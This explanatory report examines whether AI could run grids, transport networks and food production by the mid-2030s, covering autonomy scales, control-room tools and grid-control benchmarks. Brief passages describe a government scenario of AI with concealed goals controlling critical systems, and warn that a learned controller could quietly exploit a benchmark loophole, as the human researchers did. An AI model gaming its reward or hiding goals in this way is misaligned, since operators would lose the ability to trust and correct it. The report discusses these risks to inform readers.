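# Could AI systems run electricity grids, transport networks and food production by the mid-2030s?

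## What would count as AI running a grid, a transport network or a food system?

Electricity grids, transport networks and food production all use a great deal of automatic machinery, but people are still in charge, including engineers in grid control rooms, signallers and dispatchers, farmers and plant managers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement. Most current AI learns its behaviour from data, while older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The claim is that AI could manage all three systems on its own within a decade, or by 2030 in some versions.

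As of October 2026, 2030 is about four years away and a decade from now is 2036. Forecasts use the earlier date partly by convention. Governments, companies and researchers increasingly plan towards the end of this decade, as Financial Express' *AI and 2030* notes, so 2030 appears in forecasts whether or not anyone has estimated how long the engineering would take.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, sets out five scenarios to help ministries test their policies, covering almost the full range of control that AI might have. In the slowest, people use AI widely but often give it "limited access and autonomy" for legal, social and safety reasons. In the fastest, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work from 2029 and have "significant control over critical systems". The Office treats this outcome as a danger because the systems also have concealed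 goals. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. For the years towards 2040 it offers only brief outlooks and warns that outcomes become much harder to foresee.

"Significant control" could mean many things. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026), Divya Reddy and Kenneth Cheng write that AI is "increasingly entering the operating core of power systems" and turning buildings and storage sites into autonomous energy managers. "AI running the grid" could describe a program that decides when one building's battery charges or one that decides what to do when a storm brings down a transmission line, but these are very different levels of control.

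### Four tests

Scope, authority, conditions and responsibility separate the strong readings of the claim from the weak ones.

Network-level control means making decisions about a whole system, such as where power flows or which train goes first. Software that tunes a single wind turbine does not do this. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the work from inside RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. RTE's operators reroute power by changing how lines connect. They can also alter the output of power stations, trim consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries, and they must coordinate with colleagues acting on the same grid at the same time.

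Authority concerns who decides. If a program proposes an action and an operator has to accept it, the operator formally holds the authority, but in practice it can shift to the program. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely too heavily on the program and lose their own expertise. Their approval would then be a weak check on what the program does.

A claim that AI runs a grid should cover emergencies as well as ordinary conditions, because handling emergencies is much of the job. Networks spend most of their time in ordinary states, and a controller that copes with those may still fail in the rare emergencies that operators train for. RTE's operators are highly trained engineers because, according to Marot and colleagues, the job requires study and adaptable judgement, well beyond replaying prepared responses.

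Responsibility is about whether anyone has the duty to step in. UITP's *Automated metros*, a guide from the international public transport association, defines metro automation as the transfer of responsibility for running trains from the driver to the control system. For grids, Marot and colleagues rejected full autonomy in 2020, partly because, they argued, only people could reasonably provide coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability. AI has improved greatly since then, and better models may well resolve the concerns about coordination and explainability. It is harder to see how they would resolve the one about accountability, since a more capable program is still not a person whom a regulator can question or a court can fine.

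The tests yield a scale of three steps. In assisted operation, AI forecasts, warns or recommends, and a person decides each important action. In supervised autonomous operation, AI acts without prior approval while people watch and can intervene. In unattended operation, AI acts through normal and abnormal conditions, and nobody is responsible for intervening in real time. Authority distinguishes the first step from the second, and conditions and responsibility distinguish the second from the third. Scope is a separate question, because any step can apply to one pump or a whole country. On the strongest reading, the claim is about unattended operation at network level, and evidence for anything less supports only a weaker version.

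### The scales for cars and trains

Engineers in transport have had to settle similar questions already. The best-known scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, which sorts driving features into six levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may sound warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
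- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system does both, and the driver supervises throughout.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request, with at least several seconds' notice.
- Level 4: the system also deals with its own failures, by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop if it has to, and nobody needs to respond.
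- Level 5: the system does the same anywhere, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled driver could manage.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operating domain, the set of places, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. SAE International gives the example of a driverless lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its operating domain is the port and the roads on that route, in daytime. The lorry could work perfectly there but be unable to drive on other roads or after dark, so a level means little unless its domain is also stated.

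The SAE levels show which driving tasks the human and the system should each perform, but they don't measure how well the system performs them. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is still Level 4. The standard also excludes choosing destinations and scheduling trips from the driving task, so even Level 5 describes one vehicle rather than the operation of a road network. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because many vehicles described that way depend on communication with outside parties. The wording may change, since ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart of the SAE text, is marked for revision.

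*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the international table of railway automation, which sets out who does what at each grade from 0 to 4. At grade 0 a driver proceeds by sight, as on a street tram. At grade 1 the signalling system secures the route and keeps trains apart, and at grade 2 it also ensures a safe speed, while a driver still watches the track and works the doors. At grade 3 the system drives and guards against collisions, but staff put trains into service and deal with emergencies. At grade 4 the system does everything in the table, except that staff in the control centre may handle fires, derailments and evacuations, alone or with the system.

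Even the highest grade of railway automation, grade 4, involves people. When an obstacle detector stops such a train, the Office of Rail and Road also expects an authorised person to clear it before it moves again. Some lines keep attendants in the passenger cars as well. Community of Metros' *Research* reports work on their role, and points out that the formal definitions treat any member of staff on board as necessary to running the train. It is more useful to ask what would happen if the staff did nothing than to count them.

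With "the system" in place of "AI", the two scales line up with the three steps only roughly.

| Step | Cars | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | No level of its own: warnings and advice fall outside the scale | No exact match: a driver drives at grades 0 and 1 |
| Supervised autonomous | Levels 1 to 3 | Grades 2 and 3 |
| Unattended | Level 4 inside its operating domain; Level 5 wherever people can drive | Grade 4, apart from emergencies that control-centre staff handle |

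The gap in the first row makes these scales awkward to use for a control room, because advice is what Marot and colleagues proposed for grid operators. They found railway grade 2 the closest match but still thought it a poor fit, because the grades divide tasks between person and machine, whereas their assistant was meant to work on the same decision as the operator.

### Automation without AI

Driverless metros show that a transport system can carry passengers every day with nobody ready to take the controls, and that regulators will permit it. Grade 4 lines have run for more than 30 years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*, and London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, although it nominally counts as grade 3. These lines show much less about AI, because they opened long before the methods behind today's AI were in use.

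They run on conventional automation, which uses fixed rules, equations or optimisation written by engineers, with nothing learned from data. A typical rule, which an engineer can read and check, is that a train at a platform cannot move until the system has proof that every door is closed and locked.

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. One example is a neural network trained on a simulated grid, over many thousands of trials, until it switches lines in and out at good times. Engineers can't simply read the network's rules, because no one wrote them down.

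An AI agent is a general-purpose model that plans and takes actions through software tools. An agent asked to schedule repairs to a power line, for example, would look up the weather forecast, run the operator's simulation program, compare dates and file a plan. Real installations mix all three kinds, and a vehicle may well combine learned perception with hand-coded limits on its speed.

Metros could automate without machine learning because their builders simplified the train's surroundings. SAE International makes the same point about airport shuttles and people movers, which have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course, and barriers keep everything else off it. Nobody can close off a national road network or a wheat field in that way, and AI is of interest as a way to cope with places that stay open. A grid could also become fully automated without AI. If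 one runs with an empty control room in 2036 because of better protective relays and better optimisation, that won't make it true that AI runs the grid.

### One fleet, several answers

Suppose a company runs 500 Level 4 taxis in one city. Each car steers, brakes and picks its lane without human approval, so it passes the test of authority for the driving itself. Sometimes a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant, employed by the company, checks the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to continue. SAE International's definitions reasonably treat the car as still doing all the driving, but a person made the decision that got it moving.

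The test of conditions also gives different results for a single car and a transport service. When heavy snow puts the streets outside its operating domain, a Level 4 car correctly pulls over and stops, but if a city's 500 taxis all do so, the service has shut down. On the test of responsibility, no passenger has to take the wheel, but the company's staff still have work to do. SAE International's list of fleet functions includes checking that vehicles are fit for service, managing emergencies and dealing with the police.

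In this case, AI drives the cars, and does so unattended within its domain. It runs the taxi service only in the supervised sense. It does not run the city's transport, though a headline about the same fleet might say it does, because neither the cars nor the dispatch software sets the traffic signals, closes flooded streets or reroutes the buses.

How much each test demands depends on the sector, and above all on how much time there is to make decisions. A grid has to balance supply and demand every second, and it cannot be stopped safely, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators are there to prevent. Nobody can approve an action that must happen within a second, so the fastest layer of grid control has to act without permission, whether or not it uses AI. Slower decisions leave more time for approval, and Marot and colleagues point out that starting up generation can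 take hours. Road vehicles and trains can usually stop, which makes a cautious controller much easier to accept, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Crops respond over weeks, so a farmer can take time to approve an irrigation plan without losing anything, and there is less to gain from taking the person out. But a mistake may show only when it is too late to replant, and a controller that learns from harvests gets very few of them before 2036.

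## How much of grid operation is automatic today, and what does AI do in control rooms?

Software has made most of the fast decisions on a grid for decades. People set its limits, watch the results, and do much more themselves when something goes wrong. Nearly all of this software is conventional automation. The AI tools now reaching control rooms mostly help with slower work that people still do.

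### The first few seconds

When a tree touches a power line, the short circuit draws a very large current. A protection relay at the end of the line measures the current and voltage, compares them with settings that engineers chose in advance, and signals a circuit breaker to open. On a transmission line this usually takes about a tenth of a second or less. Control room operators take no part and learn of the event from an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, an overview from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that many parts of the grid respond to disturbances without immediate human intervention.

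Generators respond over the next few seconds. If a large power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Each generator has a governor, a controller that lets in more steam, water or gas as the speed falls. Under a common setting, a generator would go from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5%, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. A fall of 0.06 hertz is a fiftieth of that, so a 600 MW generator adds about 12 MW. Governors stop the frequency from falling further, but they don't bring it back to normal.

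That is the job of automatic generation control. Large grids consist of balancing areas, each of which has to match its own supply to its own demand, after allowing for the power it has agreed to exchange with its neighbours. Every few seconds, a program in the area's control centre calculates the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual − scheduled frequency)

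Interchange is the net power flowing out to neighbouring areas. B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that represents how much power the area should contribute when the frequency changes. The 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

Suppose an area's interchange is 200 MW below schedule, the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, and B is −100 MW per 0.1 hertz. The first term is −200 MW, and the second is −10 × (−100) × (−0.02), or −20 MW. The ACE is therefore −220 MW, so output must rise by 220 MW. The program sends new targets to the power stations and batteries that provide this service.

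The frequency term separates an area's own shortfall from another area's. If the same area were exporting 20 MW more than scheduled at the same low frequency, its ACE would be zero. Its governors would have raised output to help a neighbouring area that was short of power, and the program would correctly leave that extra output in place. Operators can suspend automatic generation control or adjust plants by hand, but nobody approves the individual signals.

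### From five minutes to a day ahead

In the organised US markets, an optimisation program runs about every five minutes to find the cheapest set of output levels that meets demand without overloading the network. This is called economic dispatch, and the resulting instructions go to power stations electronically. Operators may still intervene by correcting a demand forecast, lowering the limit on a line they have doubts about, or calling up a plant that the market did not select.

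A program like this can run reliably and still give bad instructions if its data are wrong. ERCOT, which manages 90% of Texas's electric load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that most of the price anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty inputs to the dispatch program. Some errors could go undetected for more than six months.

Dispatch must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major element. Two equal parallel lines that each carry 60% of their limit would break this rule, because if one trips, its power moves to the other almost at once and loads it to 120%. The extra current heats the second line until it sags, and it may trip as well, which is one way a cascading failure can start.

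The operator therefore has to act while both lines are still healthy. Ignoring the short-term ratings that let some lines carry extra power for a few minutes, each line may carry at most 50%, so the flow on the pair must fall by a sixth. Operators usually achieve this by running a more expensive power station closer to the customers. On a real network, a program simulates the loss of each major element in turn, every few minutes, and the dispatch program accounts for the resulting limits. ERCOT's version of the combined calculation needs so much computing that staff have to restrict what they study in real time. ERCOT lists machine learning as an idea for future work that might speed it up.

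Another optimisation program decides a day ahead which power stations to start. Operators review the schedule and can add stations to cover risks the program leaves out, such as a storm that may arrive early. Staff also decide which lines and generators can go out of service for repairs, and when. There are a great many of these decisions, but people have time to examine them one by one.

After a blackout, people make nearly all the decisions. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric plants. They energise a line to the next station, start that one, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that generation can keep up. They have a written plan but often have to depart from it, because equipment may be damaged and measurements may be missing. They do much of the coordination by telephone. Economic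 dispatch and automatic generation control need a mostly intact network, so they are of little help until operators have restored one.

### AI in service

Forecasting is the best-established use of AI in grid operation. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, in total and battery by battery. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines that cut their consumption when prices rise. Both tools update hourly and forecast from two hours to a week ahead. The main forecast is an average over seven types of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff use the results to spot and analyse problems in the market, and the tools do not send instructions to power stations.

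ERCOT is also developing a tool to find the faulty dispatch data mentioned above. It says that in early results the tool diagnoses problems faster than its existing rule-based method. It describes wider use of machine learning as difficult because much of its data is incomplete or scattered between departments, few of its staff have the training, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing.

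Grid operators were already cautious about AI in 2024. PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's enormous potential "will not be fully realized overnight". The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations the same year. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so neither document is a good guide to what AI can do now.

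The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone beyond forecasting and has been working with a software company, OATI, on a system to help review requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for CAISO in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe it as a pilot that uses large language models, and CAISO's review of 2025 also calls it a pilot. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, writes that the system, Genie, is now live in production. Although Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, he was reporting on a 2026 conference panel where Gopinathan himself presented the work, so the project has most likely advanced since CAISO's own statements.

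Khuhro reports that CAISO's reliability staff, who also watch over much of the western United States, receive more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages each day. Reviewing a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours of work. Genie divides this work among several AI agents. One checks the requests overnight and writes a report that flags anything unusual, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. OATI chose this structure so that engineers could check each task separately, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. One agent, for example, only extracts keywords.

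According to CAISO figures relayed by Khuhro, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Few of the other projects have a measured result from real operation, but this one covers only speed. Khuhro gives no figure for how often the system misses a dangerous combination of outages, or for how many of the 40 hours it saves. When someone asked the panel how to test for missed events, the sensible answer was to compare AI with classical methods, validate each use separately and keep people as a second line of defence.

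Genie can only advise human reviewers, who make the final decision on every request and start reviewing some requests 90 to 120 days before the outage. Even so, Genie may be close to the most advanced AI that US grid operators use. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the abstract of a conference session that OATI sponsored, describes earlier market-ready products as mostly customer chatbots, forecasting and other low-risk uses. OATI has an interest in that comparison, but ERCOT's list of tools in service is consistent with it.

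### Assistants under test

Several US government laboratories are building AI assistants for the harder part of an operator's job, when alarms are arriving and there are only minutes to respond. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes eGridGPT, a system from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real grid. An experienced operator responding to an alarm tends to recall a similar case, test the likely remedy in a simulation and then act. eGridGPT would search for similar cases, run the simulation and recommend an action to the operator.

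In Kroposki's example, several substations have stopped sending measurements and transmission lines are overloading. The assistant first suggests restarting the data link, then re-running the power-flow calculation, then changing the output of generators. The operator answers yes or no to each suggestion. This is assisted operation, but letting the assistant proceed without asking would take very little programming, and Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes more automation "especially in emergency condition". He gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of the load the tool should handle. An operator under that pressure may not examine each suggestion closely, and could develop the reliance that Marot and colleagues warned of.

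*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows that by June 2026 the laboratory had an alarm dashboard for eGridGPT running on its own computers. Choi lists many remaining hurdles, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from developers and security standards that lead utilities to avoid the cloud. He also asks how AI would handle extreme cases outside its training, and how it would fit with the certification that human operators need. Neither Kroposki nor Choi reports a trial in which operators with the assistant did better than operators without it, and the numbers in their presentations describe intended uses.

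GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has a similar purpose. It advises operators but doesn't control anything. Its language models decide which analysis to run and explain the results, while established engineering programs do all the calculations. One agent schedules generation, and another takes weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that might fail. This division of labour is sensible because a language model that invents a voltage could do real harm, but the model could still choose the wrong study or misread a correct answer. The paper *GridMind* reports consistently correct results on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but gives no figures.

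A partnership between the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services is at an earlier stage and has no results yet. AZoM, a science and engineering news site, reports that the partners will test AI tools in PNNL's research control room on problems such as where to cut power during a wildfire. The tools combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics and are meant to inform human decisions.

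An assistant that summarises information cannot help operators react to the fastest changes in demand, though PNNL gives these as one reason for the project. The demand of a large data centre can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay, an engineer at the laboratory, argues that people cannot work at such speeds and so need automated tools. He is right about the speed, but operators would still have to read the assistant's summary before acting. The assistant can help beforehand, for instance by warning that the grid is in a state where such a swing would be dangerous.

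### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy is also funding a wider set of grid projects through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The programme aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%, according to the department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects across all fields. Selection opened negotiations but did not commit the department to fund the projects, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

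Most of the grid projects concern analysis. A team led by Arizona State University will build a system to assess thousands of combinations of demand, new technology and extreme weather, and identify those that matter most for reliability (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). PNNL (2026) leads a project on decisions in planning and operating power systems, and says the goal of this first phase is to find promising directions for later investment. PNNL also lists a project to speed up the study of very fast electrical disturbances as demand grows. GRID OPS AI, led by Oklahoma State University, is the closest to real-time operation, judging by its title. Berkeley Lab lists itself as a partner in that project, subject to final funding agreements.

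A larger award followed in the second phase. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a foundation model, a large reusable AI model, for the grid. The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second, mainly to plan for new sources of demand. If it works, that speed could also help operators check many more possible failures than they can now. So far all of these benefits are only promised, and none of the projects has announced that its software will control a working grid.

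### Software that acts without approval

The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from distribution networks, which carry power from substations to homes, rather than from transmission control rooms. Many utilities have automated the response to a damaged distribution line. Sensors locate the fault, switches on either side of it open, and another switch closes to feed the undamaged sections from a neighbouring line. Most customers can have power again in about a minute, before a repair crew arrives. Some utilities let the software do all of this alone, while others require a dispatcher to confirm the switching. These systems generally use conventional automation rather than AI.

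Battery trading is a better example of AI. A grid battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and in Texas and Australia prices can change every five minutes. Trading programs such as Tesla's Autobidder forecast prices, often with machine learning, then calculate and submit bids day and night. Human traders set risk limits and monitor the results. The grid's dispatch program accepts or rejects each bid, so a large battery can start to discharge without anyone approving that decision. But the trading software is designed to make a profit for the battery's owner, and keeping the grid stable remains the operator's job. ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge are useful partly because the operator needs to anticipate the combined effect of thousands of separate commercial decisions.

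Virtual power plants work in a similar way with smaller devices. A company coordinates thousands of home batteries, car chargers or thermostats so that together they behave like a power station. When the grid operator requests power or there is market demand for it, software chooses which devices respond and by how much, because nobody could make those choices by hand for 10,000 households in a few minutes.

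Many dispatch centres in China use automatic voltage control, in which software manages voltage across a regional network without waiting for a dispatcher. The software recalculates suitable voltages every few minutes and sends targets to power stations and substations. Its core is conventional automation. China's two main grid companies have more recently announced large AI models for the power industry, but it is unclear how many dispatch decisions, if any, those models make without approval.

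### Transmission and distribution on the scale

Counting all software, a transmission grid in ordinary conditions is already at supervised autonomous operation. Automatic generation control and economic dispatch act without prior approval, while operators watch and can intervene. Relays and governors act too fast for anyone to intervene, but each protects or controls only one line or machine. In a serious emergency, operators take back many of the decisions, and during restoration they make almost all of them. Transmission is only at assisted operation if we count AI alone, because ERCOT's forecasts and Genie inform decisions that people make, as the newer assistants would.

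Automation is more uneven in distribution. Lines with automatic fault isolation have reached supervised autonomous operation, while on many older lines a crew still drives out to open a switch by hand. AI itself has reached that level only at the edges of the network, in batteries and virtual power plants. A bad decision there usually costs the owner money long before it endangers the grid, which makes it much easier to let the software act.

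## How well do AI controllers keep a simulated grid running?

Testing an unproven controller on a working transmission grid could cause a blackout, so researchers use simulators. One controller from 2026 kept a model grid running through about nine in ten simulated weeks without human help. It handled network-level control, including switching lines, which people still do in control rooms that have AI tools. But little of its success came from machine learning, and it avoided most of the surprise outages by using a test rule that doesn't apply to real grids.

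### The competitions

RTE, the French transmission operator, began the best-known series of tests, the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. Teams submit a program that operates a simulated grid on its own. The organisers took the idea from a 2017 contest to make a simulated body walk and run, according to L2RPN's *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* reports that more than 300 people took part in one 2020 edition. The latest edition, the AI4RealNet challenge of 2026, is part of a European project on AI that complements human operators.

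The simulator, Grid2Op, moves forward in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the layout of the grid, the load on every line as a share of its limit, and the output of every generator. It also gets a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour, and a countdown to any planned outages. It can then do nothing, or use one or more of these actions:

- Switch a line off or back on.
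- Split a substation, so that the lines, generators and customers connected there divide into two separate groups and power takes different routes.
- Redispatch power stations, which means raising or lowering their output, within the speed at which each can change.
- Curtail wind and solar farms, so that they produce less than they could.
- Charge or discharge storage.

Switching lines and splitting substations are cheap because they use circuit breakers the grid already has, many of which can survive tens of thousands of operations, while changing generation or demand often costs a lot (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*). Choosing the right switching action is difficult because a medium-sized grid offers tens of thousands of them, and any of them can shift power on lines far away.

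A line trips if it stays above its limit for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if it exceeds twice its limit. A trip can start a cascading failure. The run ends early if the simulator can no longer find a physically possible flow of power, which represents a blackout, or if the generators cannot balance supply and demand within their limits. A controller completes a scenario by reaching the end of the week.

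Completion isn't the same as the score, which combines two marks that each run from −100 to 100:

score = 0.8 × operation + 0.2 × low-carbon

The operation mark falls as costs rise, including the cost of a blackout. Immediate failure earns −100 and doing nothing earns 0. The low-carbon mark rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. A controller with 70 for operation and 50 for low-carbon would score 66 overall, but this score doesn't directly measure how many weeks it completed.

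### One control cycle

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to the AI4RealNet challenge in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The model grid has 118 buses (connection points, roughly one per substation), 186 lines and 62 generators. Surprise outages can hit 22 of the lines, spread over three regions. Each region has its own schedule, with an outage about every 32 hours that lasts two hours on average. The most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be hit as the least loaded.

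Every five simulated minutes, the controller first checks for outages planned in the next hour. If it finds one, it simulates the outage happening immediately, and if this would push a line to 130% of its limit or more, it tries to rearrange the grid in advance. Next, unless the grid is close to its limits, it switches off one chosen line in each region to prevent surprise outages, a trick that works only in this benchmark.

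After that, its actions depend mainly on the most heavily loaded line. While that line is at or below 90% of its limit, the controller lets wind and solar farms produce more and moves power stations back towards their cheapest output. Above 90%, it waits or makes small adjustments. If it predicts that a line will reach 130% within ten minutes, it starts a full search for a remedy.

For this search it has a library of 907 ways to split 40 substations, all of which relieved a stressed grid in earlier simulations. It also tries simple new splits near the overloaded lines, changes to generators, storage and renewables, and up to three line openings. It shortlists the line openings with a standard approximation:

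new flow on line A = old flow on A + L × old flow on B

L is the share of line B's power that moves onto line A when B opens. If A carries 150 MW, B carries 100 MW and L is 0.4, A would carry 190 MW after B opens. For the two parallel lines that illustrated the N-1 rule, L is 1.

The controller then simulates each proposal ten minutes ahead with a full power-flow calculation and gives the result a penalty score. Overloads affect this score most. A line at 110% of its limit adds 4 points in its first step of overload and 8 in its third, when it is about to trip, while a line at half its limit subtracts only a quarter of a point. Curtailed renewable energy adds a small amount.

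The controller picks the cheapest action and adds actions in other regions if they lower the cost further. If a line is already overloaded and the grid fails within 40 minutes in simulation, the controller looks for an action that would keep the grid running longer. These simulations don't include surprise outages, so the action it picks may leave the grid exposed to one.

### Results

In the final test, on scenarios the organisers had kept back, the controller completed 189 of 208 weeks and scored 64.39. In an earlier phase it had completed 184 of 208 but scored higher, at 72.93, and the researchers have not yet found out why. On 764 scenarios the researchers ran themselves, it completed 706, compared with 152 when no action was taken. The controller was also fast enough. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five-minute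 limit.

Simulating each proposal before using it made a large difference. One component of the controller, an optimisation program published by RTE, adjusts generators, storage and renewables. On its own it completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, fewer than doing nothing, mostly because it proposed changes that power stations could not make. It was still valuable in the full controller, which simulates its proposals first. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed the program, completed weeks fell from 706 to 631.

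Because of a software problem on the challenge's computers, the controller's approximate formulas kept using values for the grid's original layout even after the controller had switched lines. It still completed 91% of the final weeks, probably because the checks in the full simulation ruled out most of the bad proposals.

The controller failed in 19 of the 208 final weeks, or about 9%. This figure is useful mainly for comparing controllers on the same scenarios. A real grid with that record would collapse nearly five times a year, but the organisers made the scenarios hard on purpose. Surprise outages target busy lines and can remove one in each region at the same time. Doing nothing failed in 80% of the researchers' own test weeks, far more often than it should on a grid that meets the N-1 rule. But the simulator also leaves out many things that go wrong on real grids, so the controller's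 failure rate on a real grid could be higher or lower than 9%.

### How the controller avoided most outages

The benchmark treats its surprise outages as attacks by an opponent. The software cancels an attack before it begins if any line it could target in that region is already off. The researchers knew this and designed the controller to keep one such line off in each region. Only 62 attacks took place across the 764 weeks, compared with 2,378 when that feature of the controller was disabled.

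Completions fell much less, from 706 to 679, but these results don't show how the controller would do against the full attack schedule. Even with the step disabled, the controller still benefited from the rule, because it usually left the affected line off after an attack as long as nothing was overloaded, and this blocked the next attack in the region. It faced about three attacks a week, when the schedule would nominally allow about 16. Switching lines off also did some harm, since 33 weeks succeeded only without the step, compared with 60 that succeeded only with it.

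On a real grid, the trick would make things worse. A storm would still hit a region where one line was already off, and the remaining lines would have less spare capacity to deal with the damage. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the attack counts as a measure of exposure, separate from how well the controller withstands an attack. People found and documented this loophole, but a learned controller rewarded for keeping the grid running could find a similar one by trial and error, and its developers might not notice.

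### Learning compared with search

Earlier versions of the same controller used machine learning in three places. One trained model proposed extra actions, but any improvement was too small to detect. Another ranked the proposals and at best matched the cost formula that the researchers had written by hand. A third chose actions directly, without simulating the alternatives, and did worse after training than before.

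Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained models to predict which actions would leave the grid able to survive outages several hours later. Given one action that led to survival and one that led to failure, the models ranked them correctly only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers rightly draw conclusions only about the models they tried.

The controller the researchers submitted is therefore close to conventional automation, although its library came from simulated trials. They did use two general-purpose AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to help with the coding.

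Other researchers have had more success, mainly on small grids, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. On a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, their best version survived for an average of 98.43% of a four-week simulation. A strong learned controller without the search, trained with a variant of a common method called PPO, lasted 91.80%, and a controller that did nothing lasted 10.5%. These figures are averages of the best point reached in each of four training runs, and they measure time survived, so they aren't comparable with 189 completed weeks out of 208.

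Even there, much of the ability seems to come from the search. A version that searched without guidance from a trained network still lasted about 90% of the run, and it needed less training to do so. Rewarding the program for keeping the grid on worked better than more elaborate rewards, and showing it only the line loads worked at least as well as showing it everything. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning isn't enough, and suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and rules based on physics.

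Learned controllers have done much worse on larger grids. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict how overloaded the worst line would be after each possible action. Their controller uses these predictions to shortlist at most 512 actions, then chooses one by combining the predictions with a second network's scores. They tested it on three grids, using five weeks per grid that were not used in training.

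| Substations | Possible actions | Share of week survived, plain PPO | Share of week survived, Dogoulis and Cordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 209 | 83% | 100% |
| 36 | 66,978 | 69% | 88% |
| 118 | 73,357 | 6% | 22% |

On the largest grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's controller lasted about a day and a half on average. LJN, an engineered controller that builds on a winning entry from 2023, lasted two and a half days. Both could only switch lines and split substations, and Dogoulis and Cordy's could make only one change at a time. The 2026 challenge entry therefore had many more ways to keep the grid running.

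Five weeks is also a very small test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared two choices of power lines to keep switched off, using ten scenarios each time. One choice scored 16.5 points higher in the first phase but 4.2 points lower in the next. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller was about 2.5 times faster than LJN, but both took less than a tenth of a second per step, so the extra speed would matter only on a much bigger grid.

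Earlier winners often mixed these approaches. An AlphaZero-style program won in 2022. The 2023 winners, the French companies La Javaness and Artelys, both used trained networks, and La Javaness combined its networks with hand-written rules. Zetto and colleagues report that controllers without reinforcement learning have also reached the top three several times. For 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that their entry had the second-best ratio of score to computing time among the five top-ranked controllers. They don't name the other four or describe how those controllers work, so it's unclear from their paper whether a learned controller scored higher.

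### From the simulator to a control room

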